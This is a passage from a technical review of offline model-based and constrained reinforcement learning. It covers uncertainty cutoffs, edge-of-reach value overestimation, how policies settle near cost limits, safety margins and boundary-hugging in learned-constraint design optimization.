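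The Hopper results also hint that pursuing reward can work against staying within the data. On the medium data, the policy trained on the true reward fell after 840 steps on average, while the policy with no reward to pursue almost never fell. Hopper earns more reward by moving faster, which may have led the policy into riskier states. But the medium-replay results go the other way, so this evidence is only suggestive.

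A policy that controls its movements precisely can stay within the known region, and so avoid HALT, while still spending most of its time just short of the cutoff.

### A direct test of boundary hugging

Plotting a trained policy's uncertainty against its cutoff would directly test whether policies settle just below it. The main experiments on MOReL, TATU and MoMo report returns instead. Zymla and colleagues did measure uncertainty, but for policies trained under a penalty.

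The missing plot would take little extra computation, since the learner already estimates uncertainty at every imagined step. A researcher could run the test as follows:

1. Train one ensemble and keep it fixed.
2. Train policies in it under several cutoffs, and one policy without a cutoff.
3. Roll each policy out in the model and record the uncertainty at every step.
4. Divide each value by the policy's cutoff, so that 1 marks the line, and plot the distribution.
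5. Plot the recorded data on the same scale for comparison.

Experiments must vary the cutoff to show whether the policy follows it or settles near it by coincidence. Suppose the best predicted rewards lie at an uncertainty of 0.45. Under a cutoff of 0.5, the policy would peak at 0.9 on the plot (0.45/0.5) and appear to settle just below the cutoff because of it. If the cutoff moves to 1 and the policy stays at an uncertainty of 0.45, its peak falls to 0.45 on the plot, and the first result was a coincidence. If the policy moves to an uncertainty of about 0.9, it is following the cutoff.

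The recorded data show how much clustering just below the cutoff to expect without any optimization. If 5 percent of recorded steps fall between 0.8 and 1 on the plot, 6 percent of a policy's steps falling there is unremarkable, but 40 percent is probably not due to chance. The policy trained without a cutoff shows whether optimizing predicted reward leads a policy past the cutoff.

Randomness in the policy's actions makes the plot harder to interpret, because a policy that settles near the cutoff may keep some distance from it to avoid crossing by accident. Retraining with less randomness would help show whether this explains the gap. A policy held back only by the risk of crossing should then move closer to the cutoff, while one that tends toward familiar states should stay where it is.

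TATU and MoMo need a different measure. TATU's total uncertainty can only grow during a rollout, and MoMo's product can only shrink, so many rollouts will approach the limit however the policy behaves. A researcher could instead compare how close a policy gets to the limit in a fixed number of steps under different limits. If the policy nearly reaches the limit each time, it is adjusting its behavior to use as much uncertainty as the limit allows.

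## Training experiments: what happens where rollouts are cut short

Cutting rollouts short can produce a bad policy even if the dynamics model is perfect. The learner has to estimate the reward that would have followed a rollout's last state. If it never tries an action from that state, nothing corrects the estimate, and the policy can learn to seek out states whose value is overestimated. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, identified this problem in rollouts that stop after a fixed number of steps. Ni and colleagues later found the same kind of overestimation when they tightened an uncertainty cutoff.

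### Learning one value from another

Many methods that use short rollouts also train a value network. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. When an imagined step leads from s to s′ with reward r, the learner moves its estimate towards

r + γ·Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the policy would choose in s′. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because one estimate serves as the target for another. If the episode terminates at s′, the target is r alone. If the learner truncates the rollout there, the second term stays.

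Bootstrapping depends on the learner also correcting its estimate at s′, which it can do only if some rollout reaches s′ and continues. Sims and colleagues call a state "edge-of-reach" if a rollout can reach it at the last step but not earlier under any policy. The learner uses the value of such a state as a target but never updates that value directly.

For example, suppose a robot can stand at positions 0 to 5 on a line. At each step it stays put or moves one position. Staying at 0 gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, so staying at 0 forever gives a total discounted reward of 10. The records cover positions 0 to 3, and each rollout starts at one of these and lasts two steps. The model is perfect.

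A rollout from position 3 can move to 4 and then to 5, where it ends. The learner therefore never tries an action from position 5. Suppose the value network's initial guess for that position is 20. The learner then arrives at these values:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value of the best policy | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Learned value | 11.8 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 18 | 20 |

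Moving right from position 4 looks worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, moving right from position 3 looks worth 16.2, and so on back to position 0. Even there, moving right looks better than collecting the reward, so the policy goes to position 5, where it earns nothing.

If the initial guess had been 2 instead of 20, the policy would have gone left and the error would have been harmless. But when there are many edge-of-reach states, the optimizer picks the one with the highest guess, just as it picks out overestimated rewards.

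A neural network can make the error grow, because updating the estimate at position 4 also changes the estimate at position 5. If the estimate at 5 always stays 1.2 times the estimate at 4, each update multiplies the estimate at 4 by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. After 100 updates, the estimate at 4 is about 2,200 times as large.

Allowing a third step would solve the problem in this example. A rollout could reach position 5 and then turn back, which would let the learner correct its guess.

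Truncation is harmless when the last state also occurs earlier in other rollouts. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated Hopper trained in episodes of 200 steps, with bootstrapping at the end of each, learned to hop for at least a million steps. A hopping robot is probably in much the same states at step 200 as at step 100, so the learner had many chances to correct its value estimates for those states.

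### Perfect models, failed policies

Sims and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the learned dynamics model with the true simulator and leaving the rest of training unchanged. If model errors were the only problem, performance should have improved. They used MOBILE, a leading method that penalizes disagreement between ensemble members about the value of the next step. The true dynamics produce no disagreement, so the penalty is zero.

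The table compares MOBILE with Sims and colleagues' own method, RAVL:

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
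| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

MOBILE's score collapsed on most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets but fell much less on HalfCheetah. This may be partly because a fall ends the episode for Hopper and Walker2d but not for HalfCheetah.

The result also applies to other uncertainty penalties, because they all disappear when the model is perfect. The learner is then left with short rollouts and nothing to restrain its value estimates.

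Sims and colleagues also compared the learned models' predicted rewards with the true ones. Without a penalty, value estimates on Walker2d's medium-expert data grew past 10 billion. At a discount factor of 0.99, a policy would need a reward of about 100 million at every step to reach that value. The model predicted an average reward of 3.96 per step, the same as under the true dynamics. On one HalfCheetah dataset and one Hopper dataset, predicted rewards were slightly lower than the true ones. The value estimates therefore can't have grown so large because the policy exploited the model's reward predictions.

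In some of the earlier experiments, the penalty on model uncertainty may have raised scores partly by keeping the policy away from edge-of-reach states, which tend to lie far from the data, where uncertainty is also high. Sims and colleagues argue that this is the main reason such penalties work on D4RL. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value estimates was only 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets, so the penalty is at best a rough substitute for a direct correction.

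Model exploitation can still matter in other settings. The D4RL models are very accurate over short rollouts, but errors can accumulate more over longer ones. On a benchmark where the learner sees only images, Sims and colleagues kept a penalty on model disagreement alongside their own method because it improved performance.

### Correcting a few values

Sims and colleagues used a simpler task to identify the states responsible. The agent moves on a plane, and its next position is its current position plus its action. Episodes start in a small square and last 30 steps, but training rollouts stop after 10. The learner uses the true dynamics throughout.

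Performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to aim for positions and actions it hadn't tried, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states. Sims and colleagues call this "edge-of-reach seeking". By the end, the policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge.

They then repeated the training but supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states. This changed the values of only 0.4 percent of the states used in training, yet the policy learned the task. The experiment is strong evidence for the proposed cause, because the reward, dynamics and rollout length stayed the same.

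Outside a toy task, nobody knows the correct values. RAVL instead trains several value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest estimate in the target:

r + γ · min over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′).

The networks tend to agree where the learner has many updates, so taking their lowest estimate changes little there, but they can differ widely at edge-of-reach states. If ten estimates scatter around the true value in a bell curve, the lowest is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below it. RAVL also trains the networks to differ from one another, which makes them less likely to share an overestimate.

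In the example with six positions, suppose the ten guesses for position 5 range from 3 to 20. The learner uses the lowest, 3, so moving right from position 4 looks worth only 2.7. The policy goes left and collects the reward.

With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 on the 12 D4RL datasets without penalizing model uncertainty, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE. RAVL relies on its value networks disagreeing where they are wrong, so it has the same weakness as a dynamics ensemble. If all ten networks overestimate an edge-of-reach state, the minimum of their estimates is still too high.

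Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, had described a related problem in agents that keep collecting real experience. An imperfect model can predict states that the agent rarely or never reaches, so the values of those states are arbitrary. The agent then updates the values of real states towards these arbitrary ones. To prevent this, they run the model backwards from observed states, so that every target uses the value of a state the agent has visited. In Sims and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the states at the edge are real and the model can be perfect.

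### NEUBAY: truncation on uncertainty alone

Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, uses an uncertainty cutoff without a penalty. It trains an ensemble of 100 dynamics models and treats each as a possible version of the environment. A policy with memory then learns to do well on average across these versions and to adapt to what it observes.

Each rollout uses one model from the ensemble and continues until disagreement exceeds the cutoff, the task ends, or the episode reaches its maximum length. By default, the cutoff is the highest disagreement on any recorded state-action pair. In 21 of the 23 tasks with a 1,000-step limit, a quarter of rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Many earlier methods stop rollouts after 20 steps or fewer.

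When a step exceeds the cutoff, NEUBAY still stores the step with its predicted reward and next state, and bootstraps from the next state's value. If rollouts can enter a state only by exceeding the cutoff, the learner never tries an action from it. These states just beyond the cutoff correspond to position 5 in the example. If their values are too high, training favors crossing the cutoff over settling just below it.

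Ni and colleagues lowered the cutoff to the 99.9th, 99th and 90th percentiles of disagreement on the recorded data:

| Cutoff | Average of 12 D4RL datasets | Hopper medium-expert | Walker2d medium-expert | HalfCheetah medium-expert | Scores of 5 or less, out of 28 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset maximum | 80.1 | 114.8 | 120.6 | 109.4 | 0 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 106.5 | 118.5 | 112.3 | 0 |
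| 99th percentile | 45.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 109.6 | 6 |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 109.6 | 16 |

The stricter cutoffs kept rollouts closer to the data but produced much worse policies. In the failed runs, the estimated values of recorded states and actions were far higher than the policies' actual performance. As in Sims and colleagues' experiments, performance collapsed on Hopper and Walker2d but hardly changed on HalfCheetah.

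A small change in the cutoff percentile can greatly change how long rollouts last. For a rough estimate, suppose a policy visits states like those in the records and each step's uncertainty is independent. A cutoff at the 90th percentile then stops a rollout after about 10 steps on average, one at the 99th after 100, and one at the 99.9th after 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value estimate at the end of the rollout has an average weight of 0.91, 0.50 or 0.09, respectively, in the value at the start. In practice, rollouts under the strictest cutoff lasted roughly 1 to 10 steps.

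Ni and colleagues also give a bound that separates the two sources of error. Let H be the number of steps in a rollout, ε the error in the value at its end, and δⱼ the error in fitting the j-th update, counting back from the end. The error at the start is then at most

Σⱼ γ^(H−j) · δⱼ + γᴴ · ε, for j = 1 to H.

At γ = 0.99, about 97 percent of ε can remain after three steps, but only about 8 percent after 256. This bound measures error relative to the learned model, so it doesn't include the model's mistakes, which accumulate over longer rollouts.

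NEUBAY limits that accumulation with layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal features and restricts how far a predicted state can move in one step. Without it, the largest prediction errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings for each dataset under the loosest cutoff, using performance in the real environment. They didn't retune them for stricter cutoffs, and doing so might have improved some of the poor results. Stricter cutoffs also helped in a few cases. In the smallest maze of a navigation benchmark, lowering the cutoff from the dataset maximum to the 90th percentile raised the score from 66.1 to 86.0.

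The collapse doesn't seem to depend on NEUBAY's value learner, which takes the lower of two estimates drawn at random from ten networks. When Ni and colleagues replaced it with a more standard one, the average score still fell from 70.3 under the loosest cutoff to 23.6 under the strictest.

### Adding a penalty below the cutoff

Ni and colleagues also added a soft penalty to NEUBAY while keeping the cutoff at the dataset maximum. They divided disagreement by its dataset average, multiplied by λ, and subtracted the result from each imagined reward.

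| λ | Average of 12 D4RL datasets | Hopper medium | Hopper random | Walker2d medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 24.5 | 106.4 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 48.2 | 96.6 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 105.8 | 40.1 | 77.9 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 74.0 | 31.6 | 93.6 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 64.8 | 18.8 | 81.9 |

A small penalty made almost no difference on average, and a large one lowered scores. But on Hopper's medium data, λ = 0.2 almost doubled the score, so the cutoff alone must have left some problem in the permitted region that the penalty reduced. That problem could be exploitation of the dynamics model, inflated values or both, since the penalty acts on imagined rewards and can counter either.

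The gain on Hopper's random data is less certain, because the six runs without a penalty varied widely (standard deviation 28.5). On the maze benchmark, even λ = 0.04 reduced the average from 43.2 to 5.0, so no single penalty would have worked well everywhere.

Ni and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so they didn't test whether a penalty could make the stricter cutoffs work. Results from TATU and MoMo suggest that it might. Both methods scored well with a penalty alongside their cutoffs, and TATU's rollouts lasted at most five steps. Short rollouts can therefore work if something else restrains the value estimates.

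### Why a fixed bad value avoids the problem

Suppose reaching position 5 in the example ends the episode with a fixed value of −10. Moving right from position 4 is then worth −9, and the policy goes left. The learner's initial guess about position 5 no longer matters because the learner doesn't use it. MOReL's HALT state works the same way. Ni and colleagues say this is why MOReL can use rollouts of up to 500 steps even when its model accumulates severe errors.

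A strict cutoff can still harm a policy under termination, but here the harm comes from having to give up good behavior that lies beyond the cutoff. In Kidambi and colleagues' Hopper tests, the strictest cutoff lowered the policy's real value, but the value estimated in the altered task was still below it. NEUBAY's strict cutoffs instead led to high estimated values and poor real performance. A designer who can't test policies in the real environment is safer with an underestimate than an overestimate.

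Truncation still describes an uncertainty cutoff more accurately than termination does. In *Gymnasium*, an episode terminates when it reaches certain states and is truncated when time runs out. An uncertainty cutoff depends on the state and action, but crossing it is no evidence that the real task would have ended. NEUBAY keeps the estimate of later reward because it aims to optimize average performance across the plausible models, and a fixed bad value would introduce the pessimism it is meant to avoid.

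A fixed bad value removes the incentive to cross the cutoff but not the incentive to stop just short of it.

### Fixed-length cuts and uncertainty cutoffs

Sims and colleagues' most dramatic results come from fixed-length rollouts, so they are only partial evidence about uncertainty cutoffs. With the true dynamics, there would be no disagreement, so an uncertainty cutoff would never stop a rollout. Without another limit, rollouts could run to the end of the episode.

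Fixed-length cuts and uncertainty cutoffs also leave different values uncorrected. A fixed-length cut can stop a rollout among familiar states, and whether a state is edge-of-reach depends on where rollouts start. An uncertainty cutoff stops every rollout at the same state-action pairs, whenever it reaches them. Rollouts that stay below the cutoff can continue and correct the values of the states they visit. If every route to a state crosses the cutoff, starting more rollouts from the same records won't correct that state's value.

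Ni and colleagues' experiments provide a more direct comparison. They replaced NEUBAY's uncertainty cutoff with fixed limits on rollout length, which gave these averages on the 12 D4RL datasets:

| Where rollouts stop | Average score |
|---|---|
| Disagreement above the dataset maximum | 80.1 |
| 256 steps | 70.6 |
| 10 steps | 24.8 |
| 3 steps | 14.8 |

A limit of 10 steps did about as much damage as an uncertainty cutoff at the 90th percentile, which averaged 22.5. Much of the harm from a strict cutoff may therefore come from making rollouts short. But the loosest uncertainty cutoff scored higher than the 256-step limit, which suggests that where a rollout stops matters too.

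An experimenter could separate the two effects by recording how long rollouts last under an uncertainty cutoff, then training another policy with rollouts that stop at random over the same range of lengths. If values inflated equally in both cases, short rollouts would be the likely cause. If values inflated more under the uncertainty cutoff, and the policy kept crossing it at the same few places, the uncorrected values beyond the cutoff would be attracting the policy.

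## Constrained reinforcement learning: policies at the cost limit

Studies of constrained reinforcement learning usually plot a policy's cost against its limit, whereas those of uncertainty cutoffs rarely show how close a policy gets to the cutoff. With a cost limit of 25, many trained policies finish within two units of the limit, while some exceed it and others stay well below it. These limits apply to expected total cost rather than to individual states, so the results are only indirect evidence about cutoffs like MOReL's.

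### Steering a policy to the limit

When every policy that would be best without the limit exceeds it, the best permitted policy uses the whole limit. Fan and colleagues built an algorithm around this theorem. At each update, it estimates two gradients, the directions in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises reward or cost fastest. It then adds two movements:

- The first follows the reward gradient after removing any part that lies along the cost gradient. A small step this way raises reward and leaves cost almost unchanged.
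- The second follows the cost gradient, by an amount proportional to the gap between cost and limit. It lowers cost when the policy is above the limit and raises it when the policy is below.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with a reward gradient of (3, 4) and a cost gradient of (2, 0). Only the first parameter affects cost, so the first movement is (0, 4). If the cost is 5 units below the limit and the strength of the second movement is 0.1, that movement is (0.5, 0), and the update is (0.5, 4). If the cost is 5 units above the limit, the update is (−0.5, 4).

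Fan and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the limit from either side, given exact gradients, suitable step sizes and a cost gradient that never vanishes. The proof doesn't cover the version used in practice, where the learner has to estimate the gap between the cost and the limit using a network that predicts cost and a correction from recent episodes.

The algorithm moves towards the limit even when doing so lowers reward. It therefore suits tasks where the designer knows that the best policy would exceed the limit if allowed. If the limit is on uncertainty, the algorithm could lead a policy into unfamiliar states without increasing reward.

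Fan and colleagues compared the new algorithm with two baselines, CRPO and ESPO, on one task from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, in which a simulated robot travels to goals while avoiding hazards. CRPO raises reward when the policy meets the cost limit and lowers cost when it doesn't. ESPO adjusts its updates according to how the reward and cost gradients interact. The new algorithm earned the most reward and kept its cost near the limit, while both baselines settled well below it. Ordinary training therefore doesn't always reach the limit, even when more reward is available there, though a single task can't show how often this happens.

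### Where other methods settle

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) makes a wider comparison, with nine tasks, a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per method. The table shows final costs for four of the methods. PPO-Lagrangian multiplies cost by a coefficient that rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The PID version also responds to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. EPO uses a separate network to set its penalty, and CSPO is the paper's own method.

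| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | EPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24.3 | 25.3 | 13.9 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 25.5 | 26.4 | 13.1 | 18.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 24.6 | 24.2 | 10.9 | 15.5 |
| Hopper | 22.6 | 21.4 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 30.5 | 24.7 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| CarButton | 25.8 | 32.7 | 24.2 | 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.8 | 24.6 | 25.2 | 24.0 |
| PointButton | 24.1 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 24.4 |
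| PointGoal | 22.0 | 25.1 | 24.6 | 23.7 |

Of the 36 results, 22 are within two units of the limit, and nine are above it. How close the cost is to the limit depends on the task as well as the method. EPO finished close to the limit on all four navigation tasks (the bottom rows) but well below it on all five locomotion tasks, where cost depends on speed.

Stopping short of the cost limit doesn't always reduce return. On Hopper, CSPO had the lowest cost of the four methods and the highest return. On HalfCheetah, though, CSPO had a return of 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, while the PID method had a return of 2,798 at a cost of 24.2.

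Belouadah and colleagues focus more on training. The coefficient in a Lagrangian method grows only as violations accumulate, so it reacts late, and it can stay high after the cost has fallen. The policy then swings across the limit repeatedly. CSPO adds a correction that applies only above the limit and depends on how steeply cost changes with the policy's parameters. If the cost is 5 units too high and falls by 10 per unit of parameter change, the smallest change that brings it back to the limit is 0.5 units. If it falls by only 2 per unit, the smallest change is 2.5 units. Each update is meant to remove 30 percent of the excess cost on navigation tasks and 85 percent on locomotion tasks.

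On PointGoal, CSPO averaged 66 violations per training run, compared with 112 for PPO-Lagrangian, and took an average of 3.1 epochs to recover, compared with 7.1 (an epoch is 20,000 training steps). On PointButton, CSPO had more violations than PPO-Lagrangian, 104 against 83. It had 13 on Hopper, where it finished far below the limit. A policy can cross the limit many times during training and still finish with an average just below it. CSPO's final average on CarGoal was 24.0, but it averaged 117 violations per run.

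### A penalty that starts before the limit

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also report instability near the limit. They blame penalties that start only after a violation, because the training signal then changes abruptly. Their method, IP3O, starts earlier. If x is the cost minus the limit, the penalty is

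ηx above the limit, and ηα(e^(x/α) − 1) below it.

Below the limit, the penalty is negative, so it acts as a small reward for safety. Far below the limit, it is almost flat, so the policy gains little by becoming safer. The penalty's slope rises smoothly to η at the limit.

Suppose predicted reward rises by m for each unit of cost. The policy then stops where the penalty rises equally fast, at a distance of α·ln(η/m) inside the limit. With η = 2 and m = 1, that distance is 0.35 for α = 0.5 and 0.07 for α = 0.1. Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that any sufficiently large η leaves the solution of the original problem unchanged. In this example, the solution is unchanged only if η equals m. A larger η keeps the policy slightly inside the limit, which is arguably the purpose of the method.

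The IP3O experiments used a cost limit of 25 and a different α for each of the three benchmarks. IP3O had the fewest violations overall on two of them, with α at 0.5 and 1.0. On the third, with α at 0.1, it often exceeded the limit but earned much more reward on some tasks. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid also increased reward and led to frequent violations. Raising it above 0.5 made little difference to safety.

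Fan and colleagues treat unused room below the cost limit as lost reward, while Hazra and colleagues treat it as a useful buffer. Fan and colleagues' view is reasonable if the learner can measure cost accurately and the designer doesn't mind any cost up to the limit. But estimated uncertainty is only a stand-in for model error, so unused room below an uncertainty limit may be worth keeping.

### When the learner can only estimate the cost

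Suppose the cost limit is 25 and a learner's estimate of a policy's cost is equally likely to be too high or too low. If training brings the estimate to exactly 25, the true cost exceeds the limit about half the time. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the true cost exceeds 27 about 16 percent of the time. With the same error, a policy with an estimated cost of 20 would exceed the limit only 0.6 percent of the time.

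Selection makes this worse, because a learner that seeks actions with low predicted cost favors those whose cost it has underestimated. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) checked two common methods for this bias, including the PID Lagrangian, by comparing the learned cost estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low, which makes costly states look safe and lets the policy pursue the reward there.

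Their remedy, MICE, stores unsafe states the policy has visited and adds an extra cost to similar ones. It adjusts this extra cost by comparing earlier estimates with observed costs. With MICE, the bias moved close to zero and violations fell. Gao and colleagues also tried adding the same constant everywhere. Constants of 3, 5 and 15 all reduced reward, and violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3. A uniform correction can therefore fail when the errors are concentrated in particular states.

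Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately overestimate the probability of failure. If χ is the allowed probability, they prove that with high probability the true one is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + a term for how much the latest update changed the policy.

Here ζ is the sampling error and Δ is the average overestimate. With χ = 0.10, ζ = 0.03, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.0005, the first three terms come to 0.08. The overestimate more than cancels the sampling error, so it works as a margin. In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods.

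### How engineers set a margin

In process control, engineers call a margin a back-off. For controllers that repeatedly plan ahead with a model, *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) warns that a small back-off may not prevent excessive violations, but that tightening the constraints can exclude the operating point the controller is meant to reach. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes methods that search for the back-off while training the policy, and others that calculate it from a model's predicted variance, which makes the back-off too small if the model underestimates the variance.

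A chance constraint sets the margin below the cost limit d by requiring the probability of exceeding d to be at most η. If the cost is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then η = 0.1 requires an average cost 1.28σ below d. If the designer knows σ but not the shape of the distribution, the same η requires a margin of 3σ.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*, measured the downside of such a margin. Their controller runs a simulated home in Wellington, New Zealand, with equipment that includes a heat pump, a battery and an electric car. The car should be at least 80 percent charged at departure. The constraint allows its total weekly shortfall to exceed 35 percentage points in at most 10 percent of weeks. The margin is σ/√η, or about 3.2σ, plus an allowance for changes in driving habits.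 The learner keeps re-estimating σ from recent training episodes.

The controller normally includes a guard that forces the car to charge if waiting any longer would make the target unreachable. Yuan and colleagues switched this guard off to test the learned policy:

| Training method | Weeks over the limit | Days below the charging target | Annual cost (NZD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average shortfall | 65.4% | 288 | 2,883 |
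| Limit with a margin | 9.0% | 205 | 3,028 |
| Margin plus harder driving scenarios | 12.7% | 214 | 3,143 |
| Fixed penalty instead of a limit | 6.2% | 258 | 2,944 |

The margin alone brought the violation rate below 10 percent and raised the annual cost by 5 percent. Adding harder scenarios during training increased violations and costs. The fixed penalty led to fewer violations and lower costs than the margin, but the car missed its charging target on more days. At least on this task, a well-chosen penalty can therefore work about as well as a limit with a margin.

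With the guard on, every version met the charging target every day, even those without a margin. The guard works because the controller knows how much charge the battery has and how fast it can charge. An uncertainty cutoff has no comparable measurement of the model's true error.

In the same home, the controller's policy also used the full range allowed by a hard limit. Temperatures within a comfort band carry no penalty. In a two-day sample, the controller heated the house before dawn and then left the heat pump idle for 17 hours, while the temperature drifted from 23.9 °C to 20.0 °C, the bottom of the band.

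### Errors larger than the margin

A policy that gains reward from higher cost will move up to the tightened limit, so a margin protects it only against errors smaller than the gap between the tightened and original limits.

Covering even modest errors can take up a substantial share of the budget. In the home-energy experiment, the allowance for changed driving habits used 29 percent of the car's shortfall budget. It covers a shift of about 15 minutes in one departure or 5 kilometers in one trip.

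Small errors can also add up over an episode. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that larger margins make violations exponentially rarer, provided the margin exceeds the error per step times the number of steps. An error of 0.01 per step over 1,000 steps would require a margin of more than 10.

A margin sized for a single policy can also be too small when an optimizer searches among many policies. The same problem arises with states that a cutoff wrongly admits. The method in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tightens its safety threshold when conditions change, but its guarantee depends on the quality of the cost estimate.

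*Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) derives a margin meant to cover the worst possible model error for policies trained partly in a learned model. Suppose the model's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.01, and one update changes the policy's action probabilities by at most 0.01. If γ = 0.99 and a single step can change the predicted total cost by at most 1, the formula gives a margin of about 12, nearly half of a limit of 25. Zanger and colleagues call the worst-case terms intractable to compute and potentially too heavy a penalty. They use averages instead, and limit average ensemble disagreement by mixing real data into the training set. The method needed 10 to 20 times less real data than methods without a model, and kept costs about as close to the limit as they did. But a policy can still exploit a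 few large errors when the average error is acceptable.

Testing the finished policy on new data avoids some of these problems. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) trains with a margin, then runs the chosen policy on fresh trajectories and accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on the violation probability is within the allowed level. If that level is 5 percent, a policy tested on 1,000 trajectories can pass at 95 percent confidence with up to about 39 violations. The errors that made the policy look good in training don't carry over to this test. However, an offline learner can't run this test in the real environment, and fresh rollouts in the learned model would repeat any model errors that the policy had learned to exploit.

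## Design optimization: solutions at the edge of a learned constraint

Design optimization returns a single design, such as a set of pipe diameters, so an engineer can see exactly where it lies relative to a constraint and check it with a simulator or in a laboratory. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran such checks on problems where a model had learned the safety requirement from data, in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*. Most returned designs lay exactly on the learned limit, and a third to a half broke the real requirement.

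### Accurate on average, wrong at the returned design

The design x must satisfy a requirement h(x) ≤ 0, but only a slow simulation can compute h. The optimizer therefore uses a fast learned approximation, ĥ, and looks for the cheapest design with ĥ(x) ≤ 0. The difference between the two is the residual:

s(x) = h(x) − ĥ(x).

A positive residual means the model's prediction is too optimistic. Suppose every junction of a water network needs a pressure of at least 30 meters, so h is 30 minus the lowest pressure. If the model predicts a lowest pressure of 31 and the true value is 28, then ĥ = −1, h = 2 and the residual is 3, so a design that violates the requirement satisfies the learned constraint.

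Conformal prediction can set a safety margin from the residuals of random designs that the model didn't train on. For 90 percent coverage with 99 such designs, the engineer sorts the residuals and takes the 90th smallest as the margin q̂. The residual of another random design is then at most q̂ with a probability of at least 90 percent, however accurate the model is. The optimizer has to satisfy ĥ(x) + q̂ ≤ 0.

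The returned design isn't random, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it. Thind and colleagues prove that coverage of random designs doesn't limit how often returned designs fail. In their example, a design has two variables, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The real requirement is u + v ≤ 1, but the model omits u and requires only v ≤ 1. The residual is then u, so a 90 percent margin is about 0.9 and the optimizer must keep v at or below 0.1.

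Suppose every objective rewards a higher v, 70 percent also reward a higher u, and the rest reward a lower u. The optimizer always returns v = 0.1, with u = 1 for the 70 percent and u = 0 for the rest. Designs with u = 1 fail because u + v = 1.1, so 70 percent of returned designs fail. Raising coverage to 99 percent shrinks each violation from 0.1 to 0.01, but 70 percent of designs still fail.

The experiments used simulations of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and the water network of Hanoi. Conformal margins covered 89 to 94 percent of random designs but barely reduced failures among the designs the optimizer returned. Failures rose slightly in six of the 15 runs. The margins were small for the reactor and the plant, probably because the models already overestimated h at most training points.

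### A weak edge or a selective optimizer

In a later experiment, 64 percent of the designs returned for the reactor and 70 percent of those for the plant lay on the learned limit to within a millionth. Some form of this boundary hugging was inevitable because the objectives were all linear, and the best design under a linear objective always lies on some limit. The other designs presumably lay on different limits, such as the allowed range of a variable.

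The failures could occur because the model is inaccurate near the limit, or because the optimizer selects designs where the model is wrong. To test these explanations, Thind and colleagues compared returned designs with random designs equally close to the limit. In the plant runs, the margin covered at least 99 percent of these random designs, a higher share than for random designs in general. Coverage of the returned designs was 12 to 46 percentage points lower. Across both benchmarks, the lowest coverage of returned designs was 17 percent.

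So the model was mostly reliable near the limit, but the optimizer found the cases where it wasn't. This is indirect evidence against the suspicion that estimates are always least reliable near a cutoff. It is indirect because the limit here is on a predicted requirement, whereas MOReL's is on uncertainty.

Thind and colleagues also added a penalty that pulled the optimizer towards a safe design away from the limit. When the penalty was strong enough, the margin covered every returned design in 28 of 30 runs.

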